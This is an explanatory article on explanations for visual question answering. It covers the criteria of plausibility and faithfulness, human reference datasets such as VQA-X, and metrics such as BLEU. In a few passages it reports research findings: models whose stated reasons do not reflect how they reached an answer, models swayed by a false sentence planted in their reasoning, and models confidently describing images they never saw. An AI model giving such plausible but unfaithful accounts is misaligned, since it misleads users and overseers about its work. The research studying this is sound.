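# Evaluating whether explanations of visual question answering read like human explanations

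## Visual question answering, its explanations and the criteria for judging them

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed an open-ended version, in which people may ask anything about a picture, and published a dataset of about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images. Some questions need little more than recognition ("How many bikes are there?"), while others need common sense ("Is this person expecting company?"). One intended use was helping visually impaired people find out what a picture shows. The dataset's answers are very short, and nearly nine in ten are a single word.

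A photograph from Wu and Mooney's *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering* (2018) makes a convenient example. A man is riding a wave on a surfboard. The question is "What sport is pictured?" and the answer is "surfing". Agrawal and colleagues had ten people answer each question in their dataset, and they score a system's answer as

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

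so "surfing" earns full marks if at least three of the ten wrote it, and two thirds if only two did.

That score covers only the answer. Many systems therefore add a sentence of explanation. For the surfing photograph, Wu and Mooney's system produces: "Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard." A person could easily have written this. Researchers want to know whether a reader can use such a sentence, and whether it has anything to do with how the system arrived at "surfing".

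### How a system comes to produce an explanation

Early systems paired an answering model with a separate explanation generator. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such system, PJ-X. Its answering model first picks one of 3,000 possible answers. The generator then receives the answer, the question and the image, computes which regions of the image to weight, and writes a sentence one word at a time. It is trained on VQA-X, a dataset of sentences that people wrote to justify answers. For the surfing photograph, the generator would receive "surfing" and write a reason for it, regardless of why the answering model picked it. Park and colleagues call the result post hoc, meaning that the explanation comes after the answer is fixed.

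Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that the two models are "completely independent", which disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. This is a little too strong for PJ-X, since its generator reuses the answering model's combined image-and-question features. But the objection still applies, because the explanation may not mention the features that decided the answer.

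Their own design has a single language model write both parts. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) gives the form of its output as one string, "the answer is … because …". Training minimises

L = −Σ log p(w_t | w_<t)

where w_t is a word of the string and w_<t stands for the words before it, with answer and explanation counted alike. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) uses the name "self-rationalizing" for methods of this kind. Dropping the separate answering model also made the system about 15 times faster than the best one before it.

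There are two reasons to doubt Sammani and colleagues' claim that this makes the explanation intrinsic to the reasoning. First, the model writes the answer before the explanation, so "surfing" is already part of its input when it writes "because". Second, as they point out, NLX-GPT can explain any other model's answer if that answer is appended to the question. The same procedure therefore produces explanations of answers that NLX-GPT had no part in computing, and a reader could not tell from the explanation alone which model computed the answer.

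In a chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. For the photograph, a model might write that there is a man on a board, that the board is on a breaking wave, and that the sport must therefore be surfing. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) represents a chain of thought as IQ → Ea and a post hoc explanation as IQ → aE, where I is the image, Q the question, a the answer and E the explanation. *Uni-NLX* (2023) mentions Multimodal-CoT, an early chain-of-thought system.

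In 2026 the systems under study are mostly general vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input, produce text, and need no purpose-built explanation generator. Chain of thought is now common. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* describes models that produce internal reasoning text before they respond, and Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested ten openly available VLMs that work this way. Post hoc explanations are still used, but are now requested in a follow-up. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a VLM for its answer and then, in the same conversation, for its explanation. They switch on "thinking mode" wherever a model has one, so a single exchange can contain a chain of thought, an answer and a post hoc explanation, and the chain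 of thought and the post hoc explanation are not guaranteed to agree. A VLM that gives its answer and its reason in one reply does roughly what NLX-GPT did.

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can affect the answer, whether or not it fits the picture. Lyu and colleagues planted a false sentence about the image at the start of a model's reasoning, such as the wrong colour for a cap. On everyday photographs that the models otherwise handled correctly, the models followed the false claim 46% of the time, although the image contradicted it. With an empty remark in the same place, accuracy stayed at 94%. The content of the text was therefore affecting the answer, often despite the image. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, found the opposite failure, in which the answer didn't follow from the model's stated reasoning. They had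 GPT-5-mini state how much of a drawing must be coloured before the colour word applies. It gave 50%, then described an apple as predominantly white and answered "red". For objects with a strongly typical colour, it broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases.

### Five criteria

No single standard defines a good explanation. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners and found that their idea of quality depended on the task, though five named factual correctness. For VQA, it helps to separate five criteria.

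- **Human-like style** is resemblance to the explanations people give, in length, wording, choice of detail and form of reasoning. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, mentions two human habits: contrasting what happened with what might have happened, and ascribing intentions to people. "It's surfing and not windsurfing, because there's no sail" has the first.
- **Comprehensibility** is how easily a reader understands what the explanation means and how it bears on the answer.
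- **Plausibility** is how convincing the explanation is to a reader as a reason for the answer.
- **Visual fidelity** is the degree to which the explanation's claims about the image are true of the image.
- **Faithfulness** is the degree to which the explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer.

A reader who has the photograph, question, answer and explanation can judge the first four criteria, but faithfulness also depends on how the system reached its answer. For example, the system may have learned a shortcut, answering "surfing" to any question about a sport when breaking waves fill much of the picture, whether or not there is a surfboard.

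| Criterion | An explanation that succeeds | An explanation that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like style | Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard. | Man: present. Surfboard: present. Wave: present. Man on surfboard; surfboard on wave. Sport: surfing. |
| Comprehensibility | Because he's on a surfboard, and the wave is carrying him along. | Because filter 2 has a high activation. |
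| Plausibility | Because riding a wave on a board is what surfing is, and that's what he's doing. | Because there is water in the picture. |
| Visual fidelity | Because there is a surfboard under the man and a wave under the surfboard. | Because the man is lying on his surfboard and paddling out to meet a wave. |
| Faithfulness | Because breaking sea fills much of the picture. | Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard. |

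The inventory of objects is true, clear and fairly convincing, but it does not sound like something a person would say. "There is water in the picture" is also true, but it would equally support the answer "swimming". The sentence about paddling out is false, though it would satisfy anyone who could not see the photograph.

The remark about filter 2 comes from *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), where the example is a bird, the western grebe. The paper separates introspection explanations, which describe how a model determines its output, from justification explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits that output ("because it has red eyes"). Most readers might learn nothing from the filter sentence, even if it describes the network accurately.

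The sentence that fails in the last row is the same one that opens the table. It is human-like, clear, convincing and true of the photograph, but it is unfaithful for the shortcut system. The faithful sentence sounds like a poor reason because it is a poor reason. If the system had relied on the board and the rider, the same human-like sentence would have been faithful.

Shortcuts of this sort are common. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions in the original VQA dataset that began "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%. They built a new dataset that pairs each question with two similar images whose answers differ, and the accuracy of the best model they tried fell from 60% to 54%. Newer models still have this problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues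 (2026), in *Mirage*, withheld the images from four frontier models on six benchmarks, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The models also tended to describe the missing images in confident detail.

The literature does not use these words consistently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts understandability as part of plausibility. He et al. define visual fidelity as how "faithfully" an explanation reflects the visual context, which concerns the image, not the model's computation. When a paper reports more "faithful" explanations, the word may refer to faithfulness to the image or to the computation.

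### Why users need both plausibility and faithfulness

The usual reference for the distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language processing. They define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a post hoc text generator that learns from human-written explanations, which is the PJ-X design. Such a generator aims at plausibility but offers no guarantee of faithfulness. They also argue that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" by design still need to be verified, and the same caution applies to NLX-GPT.

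Hendricks and colleagues chose justification over introspection because most users have no detailed knowledge of computer vision. These users would learn nothing from an accurate explanation in terms of filters because they could not follow it.

But an explanation that people follow and believe can mislead them about the picture or the system. In an example from He and colleagues, a VLM has to name the time of day in a photograph and wrongly answers "noon". Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak, but never gives the time on the clock. A blind user has little reason to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who is misled about the system. The judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst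 outcome there, since the decision has legal consequences. The surfing system could do milder damage of the same kind. Someone who reads a few of its sentences about men on surfboards will conclude that it recognises surfboards, and will then trust it on a photograph of a swimmer in heavy surf.

Some writers distrust plausibility as a goal. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, warns that a justification may win trust without informing anyone, as when a system advertises the eminent physicians who contributed to it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats persuasion as an incentive of the explainer and concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. The objection is strong against persuasiveness that has no link to the system, but much weaker against comprehensibility, because a faithful explanation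 cannot correct anyone's picture of the system if nobody understands it. This is a good reason to separate persuasiveness from comprehensibility, even though some definitions merge them.

### Why human explanations cannot be the standard for faithfulness

People can write human-like explanations, judge whether an explanation is clear or convincing, and check it against the picture, but they do not know how the model computed its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge whether an interpretation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the interpretation. For similar reasons, nobody can write a set of correct, faithful explanations for a system to learn from.

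Someone who looks at the photograph and writes "Because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard" gives a person's reason for saying "surfing", since they have never seen the network. Wu and Mooney faced this problem when they set out to build a system whose explanations were both faithful and human-like. They would have needed annotators to base their sentences on the image features that the answering model weighted, which they judged infeasible.

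The difficulty is clearer when the system answers wrongly. If it answers "windsurfing" when the sport is surfing, a faithful explanation has to account for the mistake, and a human explanation of the correct answer doesn't help. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to avoid human-provided correct labels, which bring in ideas of what the model should have done. In a definition quoted by Ambsdorf, the researcher Camburu likewise writes that one must not confuse faithfulness with giving the correct argument for solving the task.

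Human explanations do not describe human decisions exactly, either. Nemitz and colleagues also asked 173 people their colour question. Those who stated a rule at the outset said on average that about 60% of a drawing must be coloured before the colour word applies, but they started using the word at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the gap to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured, and argue that people were following their rules based on how much colour they perceived. Even if that is right, the stated percentage is a poor guide to when people used the word.

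A close match between a system's sentence and a person's is therefore evidence about style, and probably about plausibility. It would be evidence of faithfulness only if there were separate grounds for thinking the system and the person relied on the same things. Researchers look for such grounds indirectly, through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models. Ding and colleagues edit the part of the image that an explanation cites and then ask the question again. If the new answer or explanation conflicts with the edited image, they take this as evidence of a faithfulness gap. If neither does, they conclude only that this test found no inconsistency.

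Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would ever find a strictly faithful interpretation, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They wanted faithfulness judged by degree instead, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for a particular model, task or type of input. A system's explanations might then deserve trust for sports photographs but none for counting questions.

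## The human explanations used as the standard

To test whether a system explains its answers the way people do, researchers need explanations written by people. They have mostly paid crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, to write them. These reference explanations differ a lot between datasets, largely because the instructions differed.

### VQA-X

Park and colleagues drew the questions for VQA-X from existing VQA datasets. Many questions in those datasets are poorly suited to collecting explanations. For example, a person can easily answer "What is the color of the banana?" but can hardly explain the answer except by saying that the banana looks yellow. Annotators had previously estimated how old someone must be to answer each question, and Park and colleagues found that questions requiring an age of at least nine were generally worth explaining. They also used Goyal and colleagues'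 pairs of images, in which the same question has a different answer for each image.

Annotators saw the image, the question and the answer. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the dataset, for which annotators had to write a sentence or clause that could follow the word "because". One photograph shows people with motorcycles that carry a "Vancouver police" banner. The question is "Can these people arrest someone?", the answer is yes, and the explanation is "Because they are Vancouver police."

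The 2018 version has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 questions, and the explanations average 8.64 words. Each training question has one explanation, while each validation or test question has three, so a system's explanation can resemble any of three human ones.

In a separate task, annotators saw an image with its question and answer and outlined the objects or regions that most prominently justified the answer. Park and colleagues collected 6,000 of these outlines, three per image, to compare with the regions a system gives weight to.

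### Captions, film scenes, world knowledge and coloured blocks

VQA-E is over six times the size of VQA-X, and nobody wrote its explanations as explanations. Li, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *VQA-E*, started from the five captions that already accompanied each photograph. Their program picks the caption closest to the question and answer, using word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words with related meanings near each other). The similarity of two words is

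s(w, w′) = ½ (1 + cos(w, w′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For each word of the question, the program finds the most similar word in the caption, and averages these best scores. It does the same for the answer, then takes the mean of the two averages. Next it turns the question and answer into a statement, splices part of that statement into the caption by matching their grammatical structures, and runs a grammar checker. Li and colleagues threw out results that scored below 0.6, which left 269,786 explanations, covering 41% of the questions they started with.

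In one example, the question contains the vague word "anything", and the explanation adds a specific detail, a "madonna shirt". Captions are a good source of visible details like this, but a bad source of reasons that aren't visible. The method produced an acceptable explanation for 90% of questions beginning "what sport is", but only 4% of those beginning "do you".

Li and colleagues had people rate the results for 2,000 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanations averaged 4.89 for fluency, 4.78 for correctness and 4.23 for relevance, whereas the unaltered closest caption averaged 2.72 for relevance. The difference in relevance is less impressive than it looks, because an explanation counted as relevant if a reader could infer the answer from it, and the program had inserted material from the answer. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for systems that explain their answers about images,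 excluded VQA-E because of its poor quality, citing an earlier study in which judges found that only 66.5% of the VQA-E explanations supported the answer.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is about what people in film scenes are doing and why. In *From Recognition to Cognition*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers a still from a film with captions describing the clip. Each worker then wrote a question, an answer and a rationale. Rationales had to be at least five words long and averaged about 16. Some workers wrote detailed stories only loosely connected to the picture, which the researchers discouraged by making workers state how likely their answer was.

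One still shows a man pointing a gun at another man. The question is why he is doing this, and the answer is that he and an accomplice are robbing a bank and the other man is its manager. The rationale begins "The vault in the background is similar to a bank vault", and adds that the accomplice is waiting for someone to open the vault. Inferring a situation from a clue in this way goes well beyond most VQA-X explanations.

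Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) wanted the questions in *A-OKVQA* to need knowledge from outside the picture. Workers saw a question with its answer options, confirmed the right answer or gave their own, and then explained it in "one to two simple sentences", including any facts about the world that a reader would need. Each question has three rationales, averaging 11 words. For a question about what flavour the fruit on a pizza would add, the answer is "sweet" and one rationale is "Most fruits are sugary." This rationale contains nothing about the picture, so visual fidelity hardly applies to it.

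CLEVR-X's explanations are the furthest from ordinary human writing. Its images come from CLEVR, an artificial dataset of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders. Each image has a complete record of its objects and their positions, and each question has a small program that computes the answer from that record. To build CLEVR-X, Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) ran these programs and noted which objects and properties each step returned. They dropped properties irrelevant to the question and fitted the rest into sentence templates. For a question about how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball, the answer is 1 and the explanation mentions "a cyan cylinder which is on the right side" of that ball.

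Explanations in CLEVR-X average 21.5 words, and the whole dataset uses only 96 different words. Salewski and colleagues showed participants pairs of explanations, one complete and one missing a necessary object. Participants picked the complete one 92% of the time, but this fell to 77% for questions that compare two counts. The experiment is evidence that people can understand the explanations, but it did not test whether people would talk this way.

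| Dataset | Images | Source of the explanations | Questions | Explanations per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQA-X | Photographs | Crowdworkers, given the answer | 32,886 | 1 for training, 3 for validation and testing |
| VQA-E | Photographs | A program, using captions | 269,786 | 1 |
| VCR | Film stills | Crowdworkers, who also wrote the question and answer | About 290,000 | 1 |
| A-OKVQA | Photographs | Crowdworkers, after confirming the answer | 24,903 | 3 |
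| CLEVR-X | Computer-generated scenes | A program, using scene records | About 850,000 | 4.3 on average |

### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller's review of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, is the usual authority on everyday explanation. It first appeared in 2017 and came out in a journal in 2019. Three of its main findings are that explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

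An explanation is contrastive if it answers "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something the listener expected or had in mind. People often leave Q unsaid. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and his co-authors cite the philosopher Lipton's point that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one, because the explainer only needs to give the difference between the two cases. For example, the missing sail is enough to explain why an image shows surfing rather than windsurfing.

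Human explanations are selective. People rarely give, or expect, the complete cause of an event, and their choice of which part to give is biased. Explanations are also social because people fit them to what they think the listener believes. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) mentions a related theory by Hilton, which treats explanation as conversation and requires a good explanation to be relevant to the focus of the question.

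Miller also found that people are not satisfied with statistical generalisations as explanations of events unless they are also given a cause. This may not apply to VQA, because much of the research he reviews is about why events happen, whereas a VQA explanation usually gives a reason to believe an answer. For example, "Most people standing on boards in breaking waves are surfing" would poorly explain why a man took up surfing, but it is a decent reason to think that he is surfing in a photograph.

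Selectivity is the trait of human explanations that the datasets capture best. The explanation "Because they are Vancouver police" leaves out the uniforms, the motorcycles and the law of arrest. A-OKVQA rationales are also selective, because the writer often gives one missing fact and leaves the reader to see the rest in the picture. By contrast, CLEVR-X explanations are designed to mention every object needed to reach the answer. In VQA-E, a person chose what to put in the caption without knowing the question, and word similarity determined the rest of the selection.

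The human explanations mostly do not contrast the correct answer with alternatives. VQA-X annotators saw only one answer, even when the question belonged to a pair with opposite answers. In VCR, the wrong options came from other questions and were added after the workers had finished writing. A-OKVQA workers did see alternatives (for the pizza, "spicy", "sour" and "umami"), but they were told to explain why one answer was correct, and "Most fruits are sugary" gives no reason to reject the other three. Writers could add a contrast themselves, but nothing in the instructions encouraged it.

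*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines social explanations as those that explicitly take the user's beliefs into account. The crowdworkers who wrote the dataset's explanations knew nothing about the user, so they could only assume a reader like themselves who was looking at the same picture. The police explanation works for a reader who knows that police can arrest people. A blind user, who cannot see the pizza, would first want to know which fruit is on it.

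### Weaknesses of the references

*e-ViL* objects that many VQA-X explanations are trivial and that a reader could guess them without the image. In one of its examples, which is close to the surfing photograph, the question is "What is the woman in the image doing?", the answer is "surfing", and the explanation is "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard". Anyone who knows what surfing is could have written that without seeing the image. The explanation is still a fair example of human-like style, because a person would naturally say it. But a system that produces the same sentence has not shown that it used the picture, and a sentence about a person on a surfboard would be false if the surfer were a dog.

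VCR has a milder form of the problem. Zellers and colleagues gave BERT, a language model that never saw the images, a question, its correct answer and four possible rationales. It picked the right rationale 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With only the four rationales and no question or answer, it managed 26%, so it had relied on how well the rationale fitted the question and answer rather than on the rationale's wording alone. The researchers' own model, which also used the images, reached 67%, and people reached 93%. Although these models date from 2018, their results still show that the human rationale can often be identified from the text alone.

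The second weakness is that human explanations vary in style. Salewski and colleagues point out that those in VQA-X range from plain descriptions of the image to reasoning that draws on general knowledge. Asked whether a scene could be from the early 1950s, one annotator mentioned the black-and-white photograph and the classic car designs of that decade. Other annotators just described what was there. Each training question in VQA-X has only one explanation, so the style a system sees for that question depends on who wrote it. Schwenk and colleagues collected three rationales per question for A-OKVQA because they expected knowledge-based explanations to vary more. By their measure, the average distance between sentence embeddings, these rationales are more varied than those of VQA-X or VCR.

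A third problem, which matters more for judging current systems, is that annotators justified an answer that was already settled and did not report how they had found it. Park and colleagues preferred this because they wanted only the evidence that supports the answer, so they let annotators see everything and then point to that evidence. A record of gaze would include more, since someone looking for a restaurant's name in a photograph may look at several other buildings first. In VCR, the people who wrote the explanations had also written the questions. The A-OKVQA workers come closest to explaining their own answers, since they confirmed or supplied the answer first, but they too wrote their explanations afterwards, and the researchers removed questions on which a worker disagreed.

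The references are therefore post hoc, like the explanations PJ-X generates. This makes them a reasonable comparison for a VLM that gives its reasons after answering, but a poor one for a chain of thought, which may include false starts and checks. None of these datasets records what people think while working out an answer, so a chain of thought that looks nothing like a VQA-X sentence might still resemble a person's reasoning.

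### Whether human explanations help models

Human explanations can also be judged by whether they are useful, rather than whether they are typical or convincing. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) did this for five datasets of human explanations in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*. All five cover text tasks, such as answering common-sense questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the results apply to VQA only by analogy.

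They trained two language models, T5 and BART, with and without the human explanation as part of the input. Their score, called Treu, is

Treu = (A_EE − A_00) + (A_0E − A_00)

where A is accuracy, the first subscript is the training condition and the second is the test condition, with E for "explanation included" and 0 for "no explanation". The first bracket is the gain for a model that has learned to use explanations, and the second is the gain for a model that meets them for the first time in the test.

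The explanations in ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions, raised T5's accuracy from 57% to 75% when they were added only at test time, and to 99% when T5 was also trained with them. For e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 91% to 68% when explanations were added only at test time, but rose to 98% after training with them. The Treu score for e-SNLI is therefore negative (−0.157), although its explanations evidently contain something a model can use.

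A rise to 99% suggests that the explanations may give the answer away. Schwenk and colleagues checked for this on A-OKVQA, which makes their result more relevant here. GPV-2, a VLM from 2022, scored 48.6% on questions that it had to answer in its own words. Adding a human rationale to the question raised the score to 58.9%, but only to 52.7% when they blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in the rationale. So more than half of the gain came from the answer appearing in the rationale, and the rest came from the rationale's other content.

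Yao and colleagues argue that human explanations should not serve as a gold standard, because two people can explain the same thing correctly in quite different words. They cite an earlier team that wrote new explanations for some items in CoS-E, another common-sense dataset, and found very little overlap in wording with the originals. This is a good argument against requiring a close match with any one reference, but helpfulness to a model is not a good replacement standard for judging human-like style. Yao and colleagues suspect that negations and counter-examples confused their models, and they advise annotators to avoid counter-examples. Miller, however, found that contrasts such as "It isn't windsurfing, because there's no sail" are typical of people, so references without them might suit a model better but sound less human.

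### Short references and longer explanations

A general VLM can easily write a paragraph where a VQA-X annotator wrote a clause. This difference alone doesn't show that the VLM fails to explain like a person, because the length of human explanations depends heavily on the instructions. Park and colleagues, who collected VQA-X, also collected explanations of what people in photographs are doing, and told those annotators to use at least ten words. Those explanations averaged 14 words, against fewer than nine in VQA-X. The datasets that Yao and colleagues studied include a more extreme case. CoS-E (in its later version) and ECQA contain explanations of answers to the same set of common-sense questions, but the CoS-E explanations average 9 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the ECQA ones 64. The ECQA team collected a sentence about every answer option and combined them.

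Published figures differ even for the average length of a VQA-X explanation. Salewski and colleagues report 10.64 words, two more than Park and colleagues report for the same 41,817 explanations.

The preference for short explanations still has some basis. If people explain things by selecting a few causes, a VLM that lists every object in the photograph before mentioning the surfboard departs from human habit, even if the list is accurate. Comparing a system's explanations with the references can help show whether it picks the sort of reason a person would pick. But the references don't show how long a person's explanation would be for a listener who wanted more detail, and they contain nothing to compare with a VLM's fourth or fifth sentence.

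The fairest way to use the existing datasets is to give the VLM the same instructions as the annotators, such as to finish a sentence that starts with "because", and compare its explanations with theirs. For longer explanations, researchers would need new references from people given the same request as the model, preferably written for a particular reader.

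## Measuring similarity to human explanations

Once a dataset has reference explanations, a program can compare a system's explanations with them in seconds, without paying anyone to read them. None of the usual metrics was designed specifically for explanations: BLEU and METEOR were designed for machine translation, ROUGE-L for summaries, CIDEr and SPICE for image captions, and BERTScore for generated text in general.

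*e-ViL* gives the example of the question "Is the girl happy?", to which the answer is yes. One correct explanation might be "because she has a big smile on her face". Someone else might give a different reason that is also correct, such as "because her team just scored a goal". Suppose the smile sentence is the reference, and a system writes "because she has a big frown on her face". A frown is a terrible reason to think she is happy, so a metric of explanation quality should score this sentence below the one about the goal, even though it differs from the reference by only one word.

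### How BLEU works

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposes a cheap substitute for human judges of translations, on the assumption that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation, called a reference. The metric measures closeness by counting shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p_n is the share of the system's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. Without that limit, "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect p_1 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". With the limit, only two of its seven words count.

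Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty, BP. If c is the length of the system's text and r the length of the reference (or of the reference closest in length, if there are several), then

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP · exp( Σ w_n log p_n ), summed over n = 1 to N

The standard version, BLEU-4, sets N = 4 and each w_n to 1/4, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions. The two explanations compare with the smile sentence as follows.

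| | "because her team just scored a goal" | "because she has a big frown on her face" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single words shared | 3 of 7 | 8 of 9 |
| Word pairs shared | 0 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Runs of three shared | 0 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Runs of four shared | 0 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.75 | 1 |
| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.60 |

The frown explanation scores (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 2/6)^(1/4), or about 0.60. The valid explanation scores zero because any zero precision makes the geometric mean zero. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark on mismatches between sound and picture in videos, uses a smoothed version of BLEU-4 to handle short sentences, but smoothing would not raise the valid explanation's score above that of the frown explanation.

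Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets rather than single sentences. They add up the counts over all the sentences before dividing, and they expected bad luck with wording to affect all systems alike. A translation containing "East Asian economy" loses marks if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but so does any other system's translation with the same wording. This is reasonable for translation, where all the references mean the same thing. But two people who explain an answer may give different reasons, as with the smile and the goal. A system that tends to give good reasons other than the annotators' will therefore score lower, however many questions are in the test set.

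### Five alternatives

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU leaves out recall, the share of the reference that the system's sentence covers. METEOR pairs each word of the system's sentence with at most one word of the reference. It looks for identical words, then for words with the same stem, then for synonyms. From the precision P and recall R of these pairs it computes

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

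which puts most of the weight on recall. It then groups the paired words into the fewest possible chunks, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. The final score is

METEOR = F · (1 − 0.5 · (chunks / paired words)³)

The frown sentence has eight paired words in two chunks and scores 0.88, while the goal sentence has three paired words in three chunks and scores 0.17. Matching synonyms helps when a system writes "grin" for "smile", but "goal" has no synonym in the reference. Later versions of METEOR let researchers adjust the constants.

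*ROUGE* (2004) introduced several measures for summaries. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by the length of the reference gives R, and divided by the length of the system's sentence gives P. Then

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

where a β above 1 favours recall. With β = 1.2, which *AVID* gives as typical, the frown scores 0.89 and the goal 0.24.

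CIDEr gives more weight to informative words. *CoC-VLA* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, describes how CIDEr counts the n-grams in each sentence and weights them by TF-IDF, which lowers the weight of n-grams found in many of the dataset's references. The score is based on the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' weight vectors. "Smile" counts for more than a word like "because", which may count for almost nothing, so CIDEr should penalise the frown more heavily than BLEU does. The exact score depends on all the other references in the dataset. CIDEr scores are not percentages, and published ones can exceed 100.

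SPICE compares content. It converts each sentence into a scene graph, a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, gives the formula

SPICE = 2 · matches / (items in the system's sentence + items in the reference)

The conversion might find six items in the smile sentence: she, smile, face, the smile is big, she has the smile, and the smile is on the face. The frown sentence would also have six, but the two sentences would share only "she" and "face", so four of the twelve items would match, for a score of 0.33. One wrong word would stop four items in each sentence from matching, which seems a fairer penalty than BLEU's. But the goal sentence would still score lower, since it mentions neither a smile nor a face.

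BERTScore compares meanings using token embeddings from a language model, which depend on the surrounding words. For each token in the system's sentence, it finds the most similar token in the reference, then averages the cosine similarities to get precision. Matching each reference token to the system's sentence in the same way gives recall, and the score is usually the harmonic mean of the two. Different words with related meanings therefore count as partial matches. However, "smile" and "frown" tend to occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings may also be close. BERTScore also doesn't check the reasoning, such as whether scoring a goal is a reason to be happy.

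### Scoring only the explanations of correct answers

A reference explanation supports the correct answer, so it is a poor standard for an explanation of a wrong one. Many papers therefore score only explanations of correct answers. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* calls these scores "filtered" and scores for all explanations "unfiltered". *e-ViL* justifies filtering with the simplifying assumption that any explanation of a wrong answer is false.

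Park and colleagues instead solved the problem in their main results by giving PJ-X's explanation generator the correct answer to every question. This choice affects the scores. When the *e-ViL* team rebuilt PJ-X and followed Park and colleagues' settings, the system scored 20.1 for BLEU-4 and 71.8 for CIDEr on VQA-X (papers usually multiply BLEU by 100). Its filtered scores were higher, at 22.7 and 82.7, probably because questions a system answers correctly also tend to be easier to explain. Someone who compared one system's filtered score with another's unfiltered score could easily mistake this difference for progress.

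Filtering also means that each system is scored on different questions. On CLEVR-X, the dataset of coloured blocks, Salewski and colleagues found that PJ-X had a METEOR score of 58.9, compared with 52.5 for a version of Wu and Mooney's system. But PJ-X answered only 63% of the questions correctly, against 80% for the other system, so its higher score may reflect easier questions.

*e-ViL* deals with this by multiplying the explanation score by the answer accuracy, so explanations of wrong answers effectively score zero. This reverses the order on CLEVR-X, where Wu and Mooney's system gets about 42 and PJ-X about 37. The combined score is fairer to systems that attempt hard questions, but it cannot reward an explanation that makes a mistake visible, even though users most need explanations when the answer is wrong.

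### Agreement with human ratings

*e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic scores with people's ratings of 3,566 explanations, all of which came with correct answers. Four systems wrote the explanations for VQA-X, VCR (the film stills) and e-SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of an image. The study used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the metric and the raters rank the explanations the same way and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

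| Metric | All three datasets | VQA-X | VCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.038 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.050 |
| CIDEr | 0.245 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| SPICE | 0.235 | 0.407 | 0.116 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.138 |

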